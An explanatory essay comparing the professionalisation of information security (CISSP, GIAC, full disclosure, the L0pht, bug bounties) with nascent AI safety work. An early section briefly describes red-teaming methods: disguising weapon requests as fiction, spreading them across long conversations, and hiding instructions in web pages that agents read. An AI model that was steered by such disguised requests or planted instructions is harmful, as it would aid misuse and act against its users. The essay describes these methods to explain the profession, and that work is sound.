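# How information security became a profession, and what that suggests for AI safety work

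## What turns an occupation into a profession?

An occupation professionalises as it gains shared standards of knowledge, conduct and entry. Information security, the work of protecting computer systems and their data against theft, damage and misuse, has gone through a good part of that process since the late 1980s. It began as a sideline of computing staff and now has its own examinations, degrees and professional bodies. AI safety work, which involves testing artificial intelligence systems for harmful behaviour and building training methods and safeguards meant to prevent it, is much younger and has barely begun to professionalise. Information security is therefore an obvious precedent to examine.

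In both information security and AI safety, it can be hard for employers to judge whom to hire. A hospital that needs someone to secure its network may have no one on staff who can tell a good candidate from a merely confident one. A retailer has the same difficulty when someone offers to test its customer chatbot. *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of a 2013 report by the US National Research Council, says that credentials are especially helpful to small organisations whose hiring managers lack deep security expertise. Such organisations can also pay an outside firm to do the work, but then they have to judge the firm.

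### The jobs in question

A penetration tester breaks into systems with the owner's permission. Without that permission, the same acts are generally crimes. The tester and client first agree in writing which machines are in scope and which methods are off limits. The tester then maps the network, looks for outdated software, weak passwords and errors in the code, and exploits some of them to find out how far a real intruder could get. The client receives a report that ranks the weaknesses and explains how to fix them. A short report may mean that the system is sound or that the tester is poor, and a client without expertise cannot tell which.

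A security manager decides which systems and data matter most, how much to spend on protecting them and which risks the organisation will accept. The manager also writes the rules on who can access what, checks suppliers, prepares for audits and runs the response when an attack succeeds. Much of this work is budgeting and persuasion, and it seldom involves breaking into systems. Results are a poor guide to a manager's performance, because a careful organisation can still suffer a serious breach and a careless one can avoid one for years.

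An AI red-teamer tries to make an AI system behave harmfully or fail, so that its developer can fix the problem. With a chatbot, the red-teamer may disguise a request for weapon-making instructions as fiction, or spread it over a long conversation. With an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), the red-teamer may hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Some red-teamers work by hand, and others write programs that generate and score thousands of attacks. The work resembles penetration testing, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a finding is often a rate of failure. The remedy may be further training or an extra filter, whereas a penetration tester would expect a fix to a particular piece of code.

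An AI safety engineer builds or runs the tests, training methods and safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. One engineer might write a test of whether a new model could help an amateur produce a pathogen. Another might train the model to decline such requests, build a second model to screen its answers, or set up monitoring for agents as they work. The job overlaps with red-teaming, because someone has to attack each safeguard to learn whether it works, and with research, because many of the problems have no settled solution. Without settled solutions, employers have no agreed standard for judging candidates.

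### Six mechanisms, and how medicine uses them

The National Research Council's committee associated professional status with six mechanisms:

1. a test of knowledge or performance
2. a course of study in the intellectual basis of the field
3. a sustained period of mentored experience
4. continuing education
5. licensing by a formal authority
6. ethical standards with enforcement

The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* says that a field that uses all six will almost certainly count as a profession, though a field that uses fewer can also count. It does not assume that professionalising is always wise, and it sets conditions for any attempt, such as stable knowledge requirements.

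American medicine uses the full set. *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), an association of the bodies that license doctors, describes the route to a licence. A doctor first takes a medical degree, usually four years of study after a bachelor's degree. Every state then requires at least one year of supervised postgraduate training, and some require two or three. Students normally sit the first two steps of a national examination before they leave medical school and the last during postgraduate training. The state board checks the applicant's record, including any criminal convictions and malpractice judgments, before it grants a licence. The doctor must renew the licence every year or two, and in nearly all states must show evidence of continuing education. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists the boards' powers to enforce conduct by investigating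 complaints, holding hearings, imposing fines, and suspending or revoking licences.

An American medical licence covers the practice of medicine in general, and the law does not require a doctor to hold a certification in a specialty such as cardiology. Most doctors obtain one anyway, partly because in practice they need it to be allowed to treat patients in hospitals. This bears directly on information security because it shows that a voluntary credential can become almost compulsory without any government requiring it.

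Medicine took a long time to mature as a profession. The Flexner report, a 1910 survey of medical schools in the United States and Canada, spurred reforms in medical education, and doctors still debate how to divide training between the classroom and hands-on practice. Law and aviation also took a long time to mature, and the National Academies left open whether cybersecurity will last that long in anything like its present form.

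### Certificates, certifications, licences and chartered titles

A certificate proves that someone completed a course, and it does not normally expire. If there is a test, it covers what the course taught, as the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Certificate vs. Certification* explains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* gives the example of a digital arts certificate from an online university.

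An independent body grants certification after assessing candidates, wherever they learned the material. Certification usually lapses unless the holder renews it, and the issuing body can withdraw it for a breach of ethics or a lack of current knowledge. The standard example in security is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). A licence, such as a medical licence, is government permission to do work that would be illegal without it. Neither a certificate nor a certification gives anyone that legal right.

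Chartered titles are a British arrangement that falls between certification and licensing. A royal charter lets a professional body award a title such as Chartered Engineer. Civil law protects the title, and only people on the national register, who must renew their registration every year, may use it, according to the Engineering Council's *Our professional titles*. The law does not restrict who may do the work. In The Engineer's *Protected species*, Andrew Ramsay, then head of the Engineering Council, said that the word "engineer" was too widely used to reserve for the qualified, but that the chartered titles were in effect trademarks, which the council defended in court, generally with success. The first chartered cyber security professionals gained recognition in October 2023, according to Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion*.

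### Protection of the public

These arrangements are usually justified as a way to prevent harm. Patients cannot assess a surgeon before an operation, and some mistakes are irreversible. *Overview of State Medical Boards* says medicine is regulated because an incompetent or impaired doctor could injure the public. The same argument applies to security to the extent that the victims of a breach are often customers who had no say in who guarded their data.

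If credentials exist to protect the public, requirements should be strictest where errors hurt outsiders, and the awarding bodies should enforce their disciplinary rules. Most importantly, people with the credential should do safer work than comparable people without it. That is difficult to test in medicine, where everyone who practises legally has a licence. It is in principle easier to test in security, where much of the work is open to people without a credential.

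### A signal of hidden ability

A credential can also be useful to an employer even if earning it teaches the holder nothing. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before learning what the worker can do. The employer has to judge applicants by their observable characteristics, and Spence called the ones applicants can change, such as education, signals. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the strong ones need less money, time or effort to acquire it.

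In Spence's own example, half of all applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2, and nobody can tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants will not get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must exceed 1. Stronger applicants will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the stronger applicants get the education, and the employer is right to believe that it marks the better worker, even though in this model it makes nobody more productive.

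The sorting can leave both groups worse off. If *y\** is 1.5, stronger applicants end up with 2 − 0.75, or 1.25, and weaker ones get 1, whereas without any signal the employer would have paid everybody the average, 1.5. If only a fifth of applicants were strong, the average would be 1.2 and the strong would gain from the signal. Raising *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't improve the sorting and only increases the stronger group's costs.

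A worse outcome is also possible if everyone acquires the signal, because it then distinguishes nobody. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone without the credential is worth 1, and pays the average of 1.5 to those who have it. If the required level is low enough, say a *y\** of 0.4, both groups will get the credential because they are better off with it. Nobody then applies without it, so the employer never sees evidence against the assumption. Spence concluded that a market can sustain "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A security exam's usefulness as a signal therefore depends heavily on whether capable people find it much easier than weak ones do. A flat fee does not separate the two groups, and a cramming course that lets anyone memorise the answers makes the exam's difficulty more similar for both.

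On the signalling account, employers who cannot judge skill should rely on credentials most, and credentials should matter less once a person has a record of work that others can inspect. What practitioners told the National Academies in workshops fits this reasonably well, although it is testimony and not measurement. Some said that certifications had helped their careers, while a few sometimes left them off their CVs because certain employers gave more weight to experience or demonstrated ability. Two federal organisations that employed digital forensics experts, who recover evidence from computers and may have to testify about it, had opposite policies. One wanted all its experts certified to make them more credible in court. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam, and a lawyer could then use the failure against the expert's testimony.

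### Occupational closure

Sociologists have been more suspicious of credentials. In *Open and Closed Relationships*, published in English translation after his death, Max Weber (1947) called a social relationship closed when its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or subject it to conditions, such as qualifying tests and periods of probation. He argued that members favour closure when they expect a monopoly to improve their position, and openness when they expect newcomers to improve it. In a passage reprinted as *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, he attributed the demand for specialised examinations to "a desire to limit the supply of candidates for these positions" rather than to a sudden thirst for education. But he also listed maintaining quality among the main motives for closure, often mixed with an interest in prestige and profit.

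Later writers applied the idea to the professions. Saks and Adams, in *Neo-Weberianism, Professional Formation and the State*, trace this work through Frank Parkin, who described how occupations use the state to restrict opportunities to a limited group of eligible people, and Magali Larson, who analysed professions as collective projects. Eliot Freidson argued that a profession's market power comes from its organised control over its own work.

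Saks and Adams also show how hard it is to separate closure from the other explanations in a real case. Parliament passed the Medical Act of 1858, which created a national register of qualified doctors in the United Kingdom, after eight failed attempts since 1841. William Cowper, who introduced the bill, argued that it would let the public ascertain which practitioners "were really qualified" (signals). He also hoped it would lead to "more skilful treatment" (protection) and reduce competition from practitioners "who underbid one another" (closure). Patients could still consult anyone they liked, but registered doctors gained what Saks and Adams call a de facto monopoly. Lobbying by doctors cannot be the full explanation, because none of the medical colleges was entirely satisfied with the result and legislators had their own reasons for wanting a uniform qualification.

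If closure is the main force, we would expect existing members to campaign for entry requirements, and those requirements to grow beyond what the job needs. We would also expect fewer entrants and higher pay, with no matching improvement in the work. Much of the research is about pay. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, found that closure raises average occupational wages in both countries. Norris and Timmons describe a consensus that licensed workers in the United States earn more than unlicensed ones, and estimate that this gap grew only slightly, if at all, between 1983 and 2019.

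Higher pay is weak evidence for closure, though, since employers would also pay more if a credential made people more skilled or correctly identified those who already were. Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, however, found that licensing in the United States left wages unchanged and widened access to the licensed occupations. One possible reason is that outsiders can learn from a published requirement exactly what they must do to get in, which is harder when hiring depends on personal contacts. Warwick CIM note that even when a profession is formally open to all, newcomers often need contacts, a manner that existing members take seriously, and enough money to live through a long period of training or low pay.

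## How did security certifications and their body of knowledge begin?

In the 1980s, business managers at the conferences of the Computer Security Institute, a membership organisation for people who protected company computers, asked for a certification like the one auditors had. They wanted to know that the people they were about to hire had the basic skills. A security manager who had worked for several insurers and chaired the institute's workshops recalled this in *An Interview with Robert E. Johnston* (Yost, 2013).

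The auditors' credential was the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). ISACA, which began in 1969 as the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, introduced it in 1978 and certified more than 200 people after the first exam in 1981. These auditors check whether an organisation's controls over its computers exist and work, but they do not usually run them. An employer could therefore learn only a limited amount from the CISA about a candidate for a security job. ASIS (2025), an association of corporate security managers, dates the first application for its Certified Protection Professional to June 1977, but that credential grew out of the protection of people and premises. ISACA did not add a certification for information security managers, the CISM, until 2002.

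### One consortium

Several associations were interested in a credential for computer security itself. Idaho State University held a workshop for six other organisations in 1986. In 1988 the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an association of federal security educators ran a conference there on a standard curriculum. The participants agreed to form a consortium to try to reconcile the organisations' "competing agendas" (Idaho State University, 2009). In November 1988 a special interest group of the Data Processing Management Association brought interested bodies together, and in mid-1989 the founders set up a non-profit corporation, the International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium. It wrote its name as (ISC)² until 2023 and now uses ISC2.

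A single credential was better for employers than several, because a manager who could not tell a good candidate from a poor one would have had much the same trouble judging five rival certifications.

Accounts of who founded the consortium differ. (ISC)²'s *Inspiring A Safe and Secure Cyber World*, its annual report for 2014, lists the founders as the Data Processing Management Association, the Computer Security Institute, the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), Idaho State University, and a Canadian and an international computing body. Idaho State University's list omits the international body and adds NIST and the National Security Agency, which would make the US government a founder. The associations shared people. Hal Tipton, one of the individual founders, was president of ISSA from 1987 to 1989, according to iTnews' *Hal Tipton, Father of CISSP, dies at 89*.

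### The missed deadline

In *Professional Certification for Information Systems Security Practitioners*, Fites (1990), another of the founders, promised a first exam by September 1991. Fites made the signalling case for certification, arguing that it would help employers hire better and help skilled practitioners stand out. It would also give novices a defined body of knowledge and study guides. Fites expected certification to bring the whole field credibility and prestige, and Weber had named prestige among the motives for closing a group to outsiders. Fites ended the article with a plea for cooperation and money.

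ISC2 did not launch its CISSP exam until 1994, partly because the founders first had to agree on what it should cover. In 1989 they finished a prototype of the Common Body of Knowledge, their account of what a security professional should know, and in 1990 they formed a committee to develop it. The committee did not settle the general contents until 1992, after the promised date had passed.

(ISC)² was also short of money and staff. It started with one employee, a group of volunteers and the support of two for-profit companies, and its board did not oversee all operations until 1997. Johnston cited the gap between 1989 and the first awards to show how much thought and money it took just to start the programme.

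The early exam was still rough. A candidate recalled in Computerwoche's *What's in a certification* that some preparation materials, and even some guidance during the exam, were labelled "Beta" or "Version 0.9". The same writer traced much of the programme to a practitioner's handbook by Fites and Martin Kratz, who was also a founder. If that is right, the common body of knowledge drew heavily on the work of two authors as well as that of its committee.

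### The first holders

Certified professionals are supposed to vet new candidates and check the exam, but at the start nobody is certified. ISC2 dealt with this by waiving the exam for experienced people, a practice called grandfathering. Johnston, who received the CISSP this way in September 1994, did not know how ISC2 had chosen the first dozen people. Those people then investigated later applicants and recommended whom to accept. When the exam was ready, they took it too, at no risk to their own certification, so that ISC2 could see how well the questions worked.

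Idaho State University reports about 500 applications for the waiver, of which 300 succeeded. ISC2 (2024) counts only 46 holders in the first year. Both figures could be right if ISC2 granted most of the waivers later, or if the 46 includes only people who passed the exam.

Bake (2024), in *My 35 Year Career and Being a CISSP*, describes how an early CISSP holder could create demand for others. Bake, who audited computer systems for the state of Florida, volunteered to help develop the exam after attending a Computer Security Institute conference. As a CISSP, Bake then pushed for a state law requiring every agency to have a security manager, and the legislature later paid for CISSP preparation. Closure theory predicts this kind of campaign by existing members, but Florida also needed the training, because most of the new managers needed help even to understand what the job involved.

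Most of the founders thought the consortium would peak at a few thousand certified people. It recognised its 10,000th member in 2002, and about 191,000 people held the CISSP at the end of 2025, according to ISC2's *2025 Annual Report*.

### Exams for narrower jobs

SANS, a security training organisation, took a different approach. In 1999 its co-founder Alan Paller wanted a way to "prove people could do the job". *The Oral History of GIAC* (2016) is a first-hand account by a Pentagon specialist in intrusion detection (software that watches a network for signs of attack) who was at first too busy to help. Two incidents changed the specialist's mind. The specialist used some of a limited training budget to send colleagues to a conference, and they turned up in sea kayaks. Then a new contractor, whose excellent CV proved to be bogus, could not install a program that required little more than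 clicking "next".

Paller and the author's team decided that there was no such thing as a general "security guy" to test. Experts specialized in areas such as firewalls, intrusion detection, Windows, Unix and forensics, and each test had to start by defining the job. The author joined SANS in January 2000 and spent the next year working out how to teach and test these skills. SANS settled on the name Global Information Assurance Certification (GIAC). The author describes the first question writers as "two guys and a dog". The candidate who praised the first CISSP exam in Computerwoche was less happy with SANS, which returned a required paper with mistaken corrections.

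Demand jumped after the attacks of September 2001, and every SANS class sold out. In the early 2000s, CompTIA, an information technology trade association, added a more basic exam called Security+.

### How an exam is made

A certification exam normally starts with a job task analysis, a survey of what practitioners do. At ISC2, a psychometrician, a specialist in measuring knowledge and ability, leads the analysis (Dawadi, 2019, *Integrating Industry Certifications into Four-Year Degree Programs*). Typically, a panel of practitioners lists the tasks in the job and a larger sample rates each one. Tasks with high ratings get more questions. GIAC came to rate the items on its lists by how important, critical and frequent they were.

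Basing the exam on a job task analysis ties it to the job and helps the issuer respond to candidates who complain that they failed on something irrelevant. But the analysis surveys current practice, so the exam can fall behind when the work changes. ISC2 updated the outlines of its three advanced certifications in 2025 after leaving them unchanged for several years. A job task analysis also doesn't separate good practice from bad. If most practitioners spend their time on paperwork, paperwork will make up much of the exam whether or not it makes anyone safer.

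Practitioners then write the questions. In 2025 more than 1,800 volunteers helped ISC2 create or improve over 10,000 questions, and ISC2 valued their donated expertise at about $2 million in its accounts. New questions first appear unscored in real exams so that ISC2 can see how many candidates get them right. According to Johnston, 50 of the 250 questions in an exam were unscored.

The pass mark depends on expert judgement. In one common method, a panel estimates how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates. For three questions rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected score is 1.8 out of 3, so the pass mark is 60%. Expecting more of a barely competent candidate raises the mark, and the panel has to judge how much to expect because it can't be calculated.

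The CISSP exam used to count correct answers and now estimates a candidate's ability. It began as a paper test, became a six-hour computerised one, and then became adaptive for candidates taking it in English, in 2017 or 2018 (ISC2 has given both dates). Other languages followed in 2024. In an adaptive test, the computer chooses harder questions for candidates who are doing well and easier ones for those who are struggling, until it can place them above or below the required level. Two people can therefore pass after answering different questions, and different numbers of them. An undated guide from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, gives the length as 100 to 150 questions in three hours.

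### Becoming and staying certified

To become a CISSP, a candidate must pass the exam and have five years of related work experience, although a four-year degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. People who pass without the experience become Associates of ISC2 and have six years to gain it. An existing holder normally endorses the application by vouching for the candidate's work history. The requirements were once lighter. Softpanorama's *CISSP certification*, an undated personal page, lists three years of experience and an exam fee of $450, while ANSI's guide lists five years and $749.

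CISSP holders must follow a code of ethics, and ISC2's board can revoke the certification of anyone who knowingly breaks it. This is a milder sanction than losing a medical licence, because someone who loses the CISSP can still be hired to do security work.

To renew, a holder must earn 120 credits of continuing education every three years, for example by attending webinars, conferences or courses. One credit is normally an hour, so this takes about 40 hours a year. Holders also pay an annual fee of $125, according to ANSI's guide. The credits show that a holder has spent time on the subject, but they are weaker evidence of learning than another exam would be.

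The CISSP covers three of the National Research Council's six mechanisms, with a test, continuing education and an enforceable ethics code. It requires experience but not a mentor. It does not require a course of study, and no government requires people to hold it to practise, although the US Department of Defense put it on a list of certifications for its security staff.

Outside bodies also assess the organisations that issue certifications. ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for organisations that certify people, and in the United States the ANSI National Accreditation Board assesses organisations against it. In 2004 the CISSP became the first security certification to gain this accreditation. ISC2 must renew the accreditation every five years and last did so in 2024.

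According to ISC2, accreditation assures that its programmes are relevant, effective, fair and unbiased. Fairness is easier to support than effectiveness, because assessors can examine how an organisation develops its questions, handles appeals and separates its training business from its exams. They do not track whether candidates who pass go on to protect systems better than those who fail.

### What the CISSP covers

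Around 2000 the exam had ten domains, or subject areas. It now has eight. The table shows roughly where the old subjects went.

| Domain around 2000 | Where most of it sits now |
|---|---|
| Security management practices | Security and risk management |
| Law, investigations and ethics | Security and risk management |
| Business continuity and disaster recovery planning | Security and risk management; security operations |
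| Security architecture and models | Security architecture and engineering |
| Cryptography | Security architecture and engineering |
| Physical security | Security architecture and engineering; security operations |
| Telecommunications and network security | Communication and network security |
| Access control systems and methodology | Identity and access management |
| Applications and systems development | Software development security |
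| Operations security | Security operations |

The two remaining domains, asset security and security assessment and testing, gather material that the older scheme spread across several headings.

An exam this broad cannot test any one subject in depth. It has 100 to 150 questions, an average of 12 to 19 per domain, and some of those are unscored trials. That is enough to check whether a candidate knows what encryption is for and when to use it, but not whether they could find a flaw in an encryption program.

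The breadth suits the security manager described earlier, who has to weigh legal duties against a budget and talk sensibly to lawyers, network engineers and software developers. It is much less useful to the penetration tester, because breaking into systems is one topic among many. Digital forensics and secure programming are also covered only briefly. ISC2 launched separate certifications in secure software in 2008 and forensics in 2013, which suggests it saw room for more depth in both.

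The emphasis on management also fits the founders' aims. According to Idaho State University, they wanted security staff to report directly to senior management instead of only to the computing department, and to have more influence over policy and risk. They also had reason to want technical knowledge included. Johnston had seen companies in the 1980s put business managers in charge of computer security, and those managers asked for things the systems could not do.

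### Who pays for the standard

Setting up a certification is financially risky. The foundation attached to ISACA's predecessor nearly went bankrupt in 1979, the year after the CISA was introduced, and needed a $10,000 grant from its parent association. ISC2 is long past that stage, with $65 million in operating reserves at the end of 2025. Nearly all its income comes from people seeking, studying for or keeping its credentials. The figures below come from the audited accounts in ISC2's 2025 report and in (ISC)2's *2022 Annual Report*.

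| Income, US$ millions | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Renewal fees | 22.0 | 33.2 |
| Education | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| All operating revenue | 79.3 | 98.9 |

The body that decides what security professionals should know therefore earns more when more people seek its certifications. This gives it a financial reason to add credentials, sell courses for them and persuade employers and governments to recognise them. In 2025 ISC2 dealt with more than 500 policymakers and other stakeholders around the world and launched several new certificates, including one in AI strategy. Since 2022 it has also offered free training and a free exam for an entry-level certification. More than a million people enrolled, over 65,000 earned the certification and nearly 9,000 of those went on to a more advanced one. The scheme opened the field to people who could not have paid and brought ISC2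 new members.

Help Net Security's *(ISC)2 Offers Grandfathering Process For Advanced Architecture And Management Certifications* reported that experienced CISSPs could apply for two of the advanced credentials through grandfathering, for a fee of $450. A new credential needs its first holders, as the CISSP did, but here the exemption also brought in money.

An issuer can push for volume only so far, because employers would stop trusting an exam that anybody could pass. In 2022 ISC2 finished a second trial of remotely supervised exams taken at home and rejected them as not secure enough, although they would have been more convenient for candidates. As a non-profit, ISC2 has no shareholders to pay. Its members elect the board, and in 2022 they voted down bylaw changes that the board had proposed. But existing members may gain from keeping the credential scarce, while ISC2 gains financially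 from having more holders, and neither interest is the same as the public's interest in secure systems.

Renewal fees create a further conflict. They rose by half between 2022 and 2025, and they rose in 2025 while exam income fell by 8%. Requiring every holder to pass a new exam every few years would give employers better evidence that holders had kept up with the field, but the certifying body would lose the annual fee from anyone who failed or declined to take it.

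## How did hackers become employable security experts without certificates?

While ISC2's founders were still working out what an exam should cover, other people, who called themselves hackers, were getting into security work by finding and publishing software flaws. Some of them broke into other people's computers, and others mainly enjoyed taking systems apart. *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 history by Goerzen and Coleman that draws on archives and dozens of interviews, explains how employers came to trust them. Hackers published research that others could check and worked on their image through publicity stunts, friendly journalists and talk of black, grey and white "hats", which indicated how willing someone was to break the law. A reviewer who was present for much of this praised the history in a Shostack + Friends Blog post, also titled *Wearing Many Hats*, but corrected one point about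 how early activists began to worry about surveillance.

### Full disclosure

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Internet Worm, spread across the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by setting up an emergency team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's manager, Pethia, described its methods to the US Senate in 1996. When someone reported a flaw, CERT worked privately with the vendor on a repair. Unless there was a major threat, it published nothing until a repair or workaround was available. It then sent an advisory directly to more than 100,000 sites. Pethia said that intruders shared attack methods quickly, while overworked administrators struggled to keep up.

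Some administrators thought this caution left them exposed to attacks that intruders already knew about. Hawkinson (1994), in *Re*, an email to a discussion list, quoted a correspondent who had told CERT seven months earlier about a way to capture network logins. The correspondent said intruders had since broken into "tens of thousands" of sites. Hawkinson's own site had suffered the same kind of attack in October 1993 and announced it publicly, against CERT's advice. Many other administrators then wrote in to say it had happened to them too.

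Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 for people who wanted the details of security flaws. Its welcome message, Bugtraq (1995), invited discussion of holes in the Unix operating system: "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". This was full disclosure, the practice of publishing flaws so that administrators can protect themselves and vendors have to fix them. The first post in the archive, from 16 November, was about a CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied that it "contained exactly the information I wanted to see", as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of their history.

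Anyone could join the Bugtraq mailing list. Hawkinson contrasted it with a proposed list for "real" administrators, noting that Bugtraq "doesn't require you to _be_ anyone to read it". People at NASA exchanged messages with hackers who wrote from domains such as crimelab.com. Chasin started screening posts in June 1995 because of the "noise", and moderation later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and booby-trapped code. The list gained its 10,000th subscriber in May 1997 (Aleph One, 1997, *Administratrivia*).

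Publishing a flaw also helps attackers. In Davidson's *Hackers enter corporate loop* (2000), one technology analyst compared it to "publicizing the blueprint for burglar alarms in banks". This objection is strong if nobody else has found the flaw, because attackers may then exploit it before the vendor repairs it, but weak if intruders are already using it. Even a quick repair may come too late for the many sites that are slow to install it. But Pethia's testimony also supported the hackers' complaint about vendors. He saw no evidence that most products were becoming more secure, and he did not expect vendors to change until customers demanded it.

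### The campaign against Microsoft

Vendors often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical". The L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, took "make the theoretical practical" as its slogan, and Microsoft became the main target. The company was marketing Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, as more secure than Unix. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a software developer, released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy NT's file of scrambled passwords. The L0pht's tool, L0phtCrack, could recover the passwords from that file. Microsoft denied that pwdump revealed a security flaw and said the program showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts.

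Customers had evidence beyond what either side claimed. *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords* (Lange, 1997) reported that several experts had verified code that exposed NT passwords, and that the code was circulating on a mailing list.

That summer a hacker called Hobbit (Al Walker) described a series of problems in Microsoft's products at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Microsoft's director of NT architecture interrupted from the audience to dispute a point about encryption. Microsoft staff then met Walker, Yobie Benjamin and the L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, at what people later called "The Dinner". NT's marketing director said publicly that "the hackers do a service". Benjamin thought the meeting was a good first effort, but Mudge nearly walked out. "They were so not getting it," he told a reporter. A couple of weeks later the L0pht released a new version of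 L0phtCrack along with a long public attack on NT.

ITPro Today's *Microsoft hops in bed with NT hackers* reports that Benjamin was already an executive at Cambridge Technology Partners, a consulting firm. So not all of the critics were outsiders trying to get into the industry.

### Selling the L0pht

*Odd jobs* (2009) recounts how the L0pht became famous in 1998, when its members testified to the US Senate about poor government security. They said they could shut down the internet in 30 minutes. Their consulting income wasn't enough to pay everyone a salary, so they looked for investors.

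In Decipher's oral history *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), the group's members describe their negotiations with Cambridge Technology Partners. Mudge doubted that the firm understood what it was buying and offered to show it with a penetration test. The hackers got into executives' voicemail by trying passwords such as 1234. There they heard a vice president discussing the deal and learned how much the firm was willing to pay. When they presented their findings, the executives realised what had happened and never spoke to them again. The test proved the group's skill, but it also showed the firm that the hackers would use what they found against a prospective partner.

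In January 2000 the L0pht joined @stake, a new security consultancy. The company's press release, @Stake (2000), called this a merger and announced $10 million from the investment firm Battery Ventures. Davidson called it an acquisition and quoted an @stake vice president who admitted the cultures might clash but said of the hackers, "they're the best". The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had already hired the L0pht as consultants.

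The members had hoped to continue their research full time. One of them, Weld Pond, recalled that hardly anyone paid for research then and that doing it as a job may have been wishful thinking. The investors brought in a chief executive, who fired another member, Space Rogue. Other hackers accused the group of selling out. Some critics encouraged their peers to break into the systems of hackers who had turned professional. These break-ins succeeded so often that professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage, according to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*.

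### Microsoft hires its critics

In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's "highest priority". The company hired several hackers, including Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake. Snyder started BlueHat, a conference where outside hackers taught Microsoft staff. More than 1,000 employees came to one BlueHat event, where eWeek counted six invited hackers. eWeek's *Microsoft Welcomes Hackers* describes a session in which David Maynor showed how a device plugged into a USB port could load attack code straight into a Windows computer's memory. By 2006 Microsoft was presenting a whole track at Black Hat about an unreleased product to get researchers' comments (Toulouse 2006, *Microsoft presenting at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas*).

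Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers had already established themselves as credible security experts by the time companies and governments suddenly wanted such experts. They also argue that the hackers' campaign damaged Microsoft's reputation and eventually forced it to change, but the evidence supports this claim less well. Many of their interviewees took part in these events and may overstate their own influence. Almost five years also passed between the dinner and Gates's announcement, and in that time the dotcom boom, fears about the year 2000 bug and the attacks of September 2001 all increased demand for security.

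### How a reputation worked

Hackers published flaws with enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the attack. If the attack worked, the finder's schooling and employment history did not matter much. Conference talks added a second check, because the organisers chose the speakers and people in the audience could object, as Microsoft's architect did.

The finder also needed a name to attach the work to. Some hackers dropped their online handles in the 1990s to get credit for their discoveries when they applied for jobs. But a handle also worked if the hacker kept it long enough for people to associate it with a body of work. Mudge became a vice president of @stake while still using only the handle, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infamous Internet Hackers Become Security Consultants*.

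Bug bounties later made this route more formal. A company announces which systems outsiders may attack and roughly what it will pay for each kind of flaw. When a hunter reports a flaw, the company checks the report, decides how serious the flaw is and normally pays only the first person to report it. Netscape ran an early programme in 1995. According to *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025), Google and Meta made the idea widely known in the early 2010s, and the US Defense Department made it respectable with "Hack the Pentagon" in 2016. Many programmes now run through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle payments and award hunters reputation points.

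Hunters do not put much value on those points. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 159 hunters to rate the importance of various benefits and used the answers to estimate a "worth" for each. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, career opportunities 0.091 and reputation 0.048. In their model, the probability that a hunter prefers one benefit to another is the first benefit's worth divided by the sum of the two, so the chance that a hunter ranks money above reputation is 0.191/(0.191 + 0.048), or about 80%.

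Reputation still affects how companies treat hunters. In 24 interviews, nine hunters said that companies do not take people seriously without it, and five said it brought them invitations to private programmes, which often have less competition. Beginners need valid reports to build a reputation, but companies may not take their reports seriously until they have one. Managers told Plantin and Hurel that they received large numbers of duplicates, irrelevant reports and unedited output from scanning software. Because someone has to read every report, even a system open to anyone ends up sorting people by their record.

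Some hunters do find work this way. Eight of those Akgul and colleagues interviewed had made professional contacts who helped their careers. Security Magazine's *HackerOne's 2020 Hacker Report* reports that 78% of hackers in a HackerOne survey had used their experience to find or compete for a job. This figure is weak evidence of how many were hired, because it includes hackers who only competed for a job and because HackerOne needs hackers to join its platform.

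### The costs of the open route

A third of the 159 hunters had no education beyond secondary school, although most were under 30 and some may still have been studying. More of them lived in South Asia than in any other region. The route was open to people whom a degree requirement would have excluded. But only two of the hunters were women, so dropping formal entry requirements was not enough to bring in a broad mix of people.

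Bounty hunting also takes a lot of unpaid time. A hunter can search for weeks and find nothing, or find a flaw that someone else has just reported. Of the 115 surveyed hunters whose bounty income was recorded, 90 made less than $30,000 a year from bounties, though most hunted part time. Most payments are closer to $200 than $2,000, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*. Four interviewees kept a full-time job elsewhere for financial stability.

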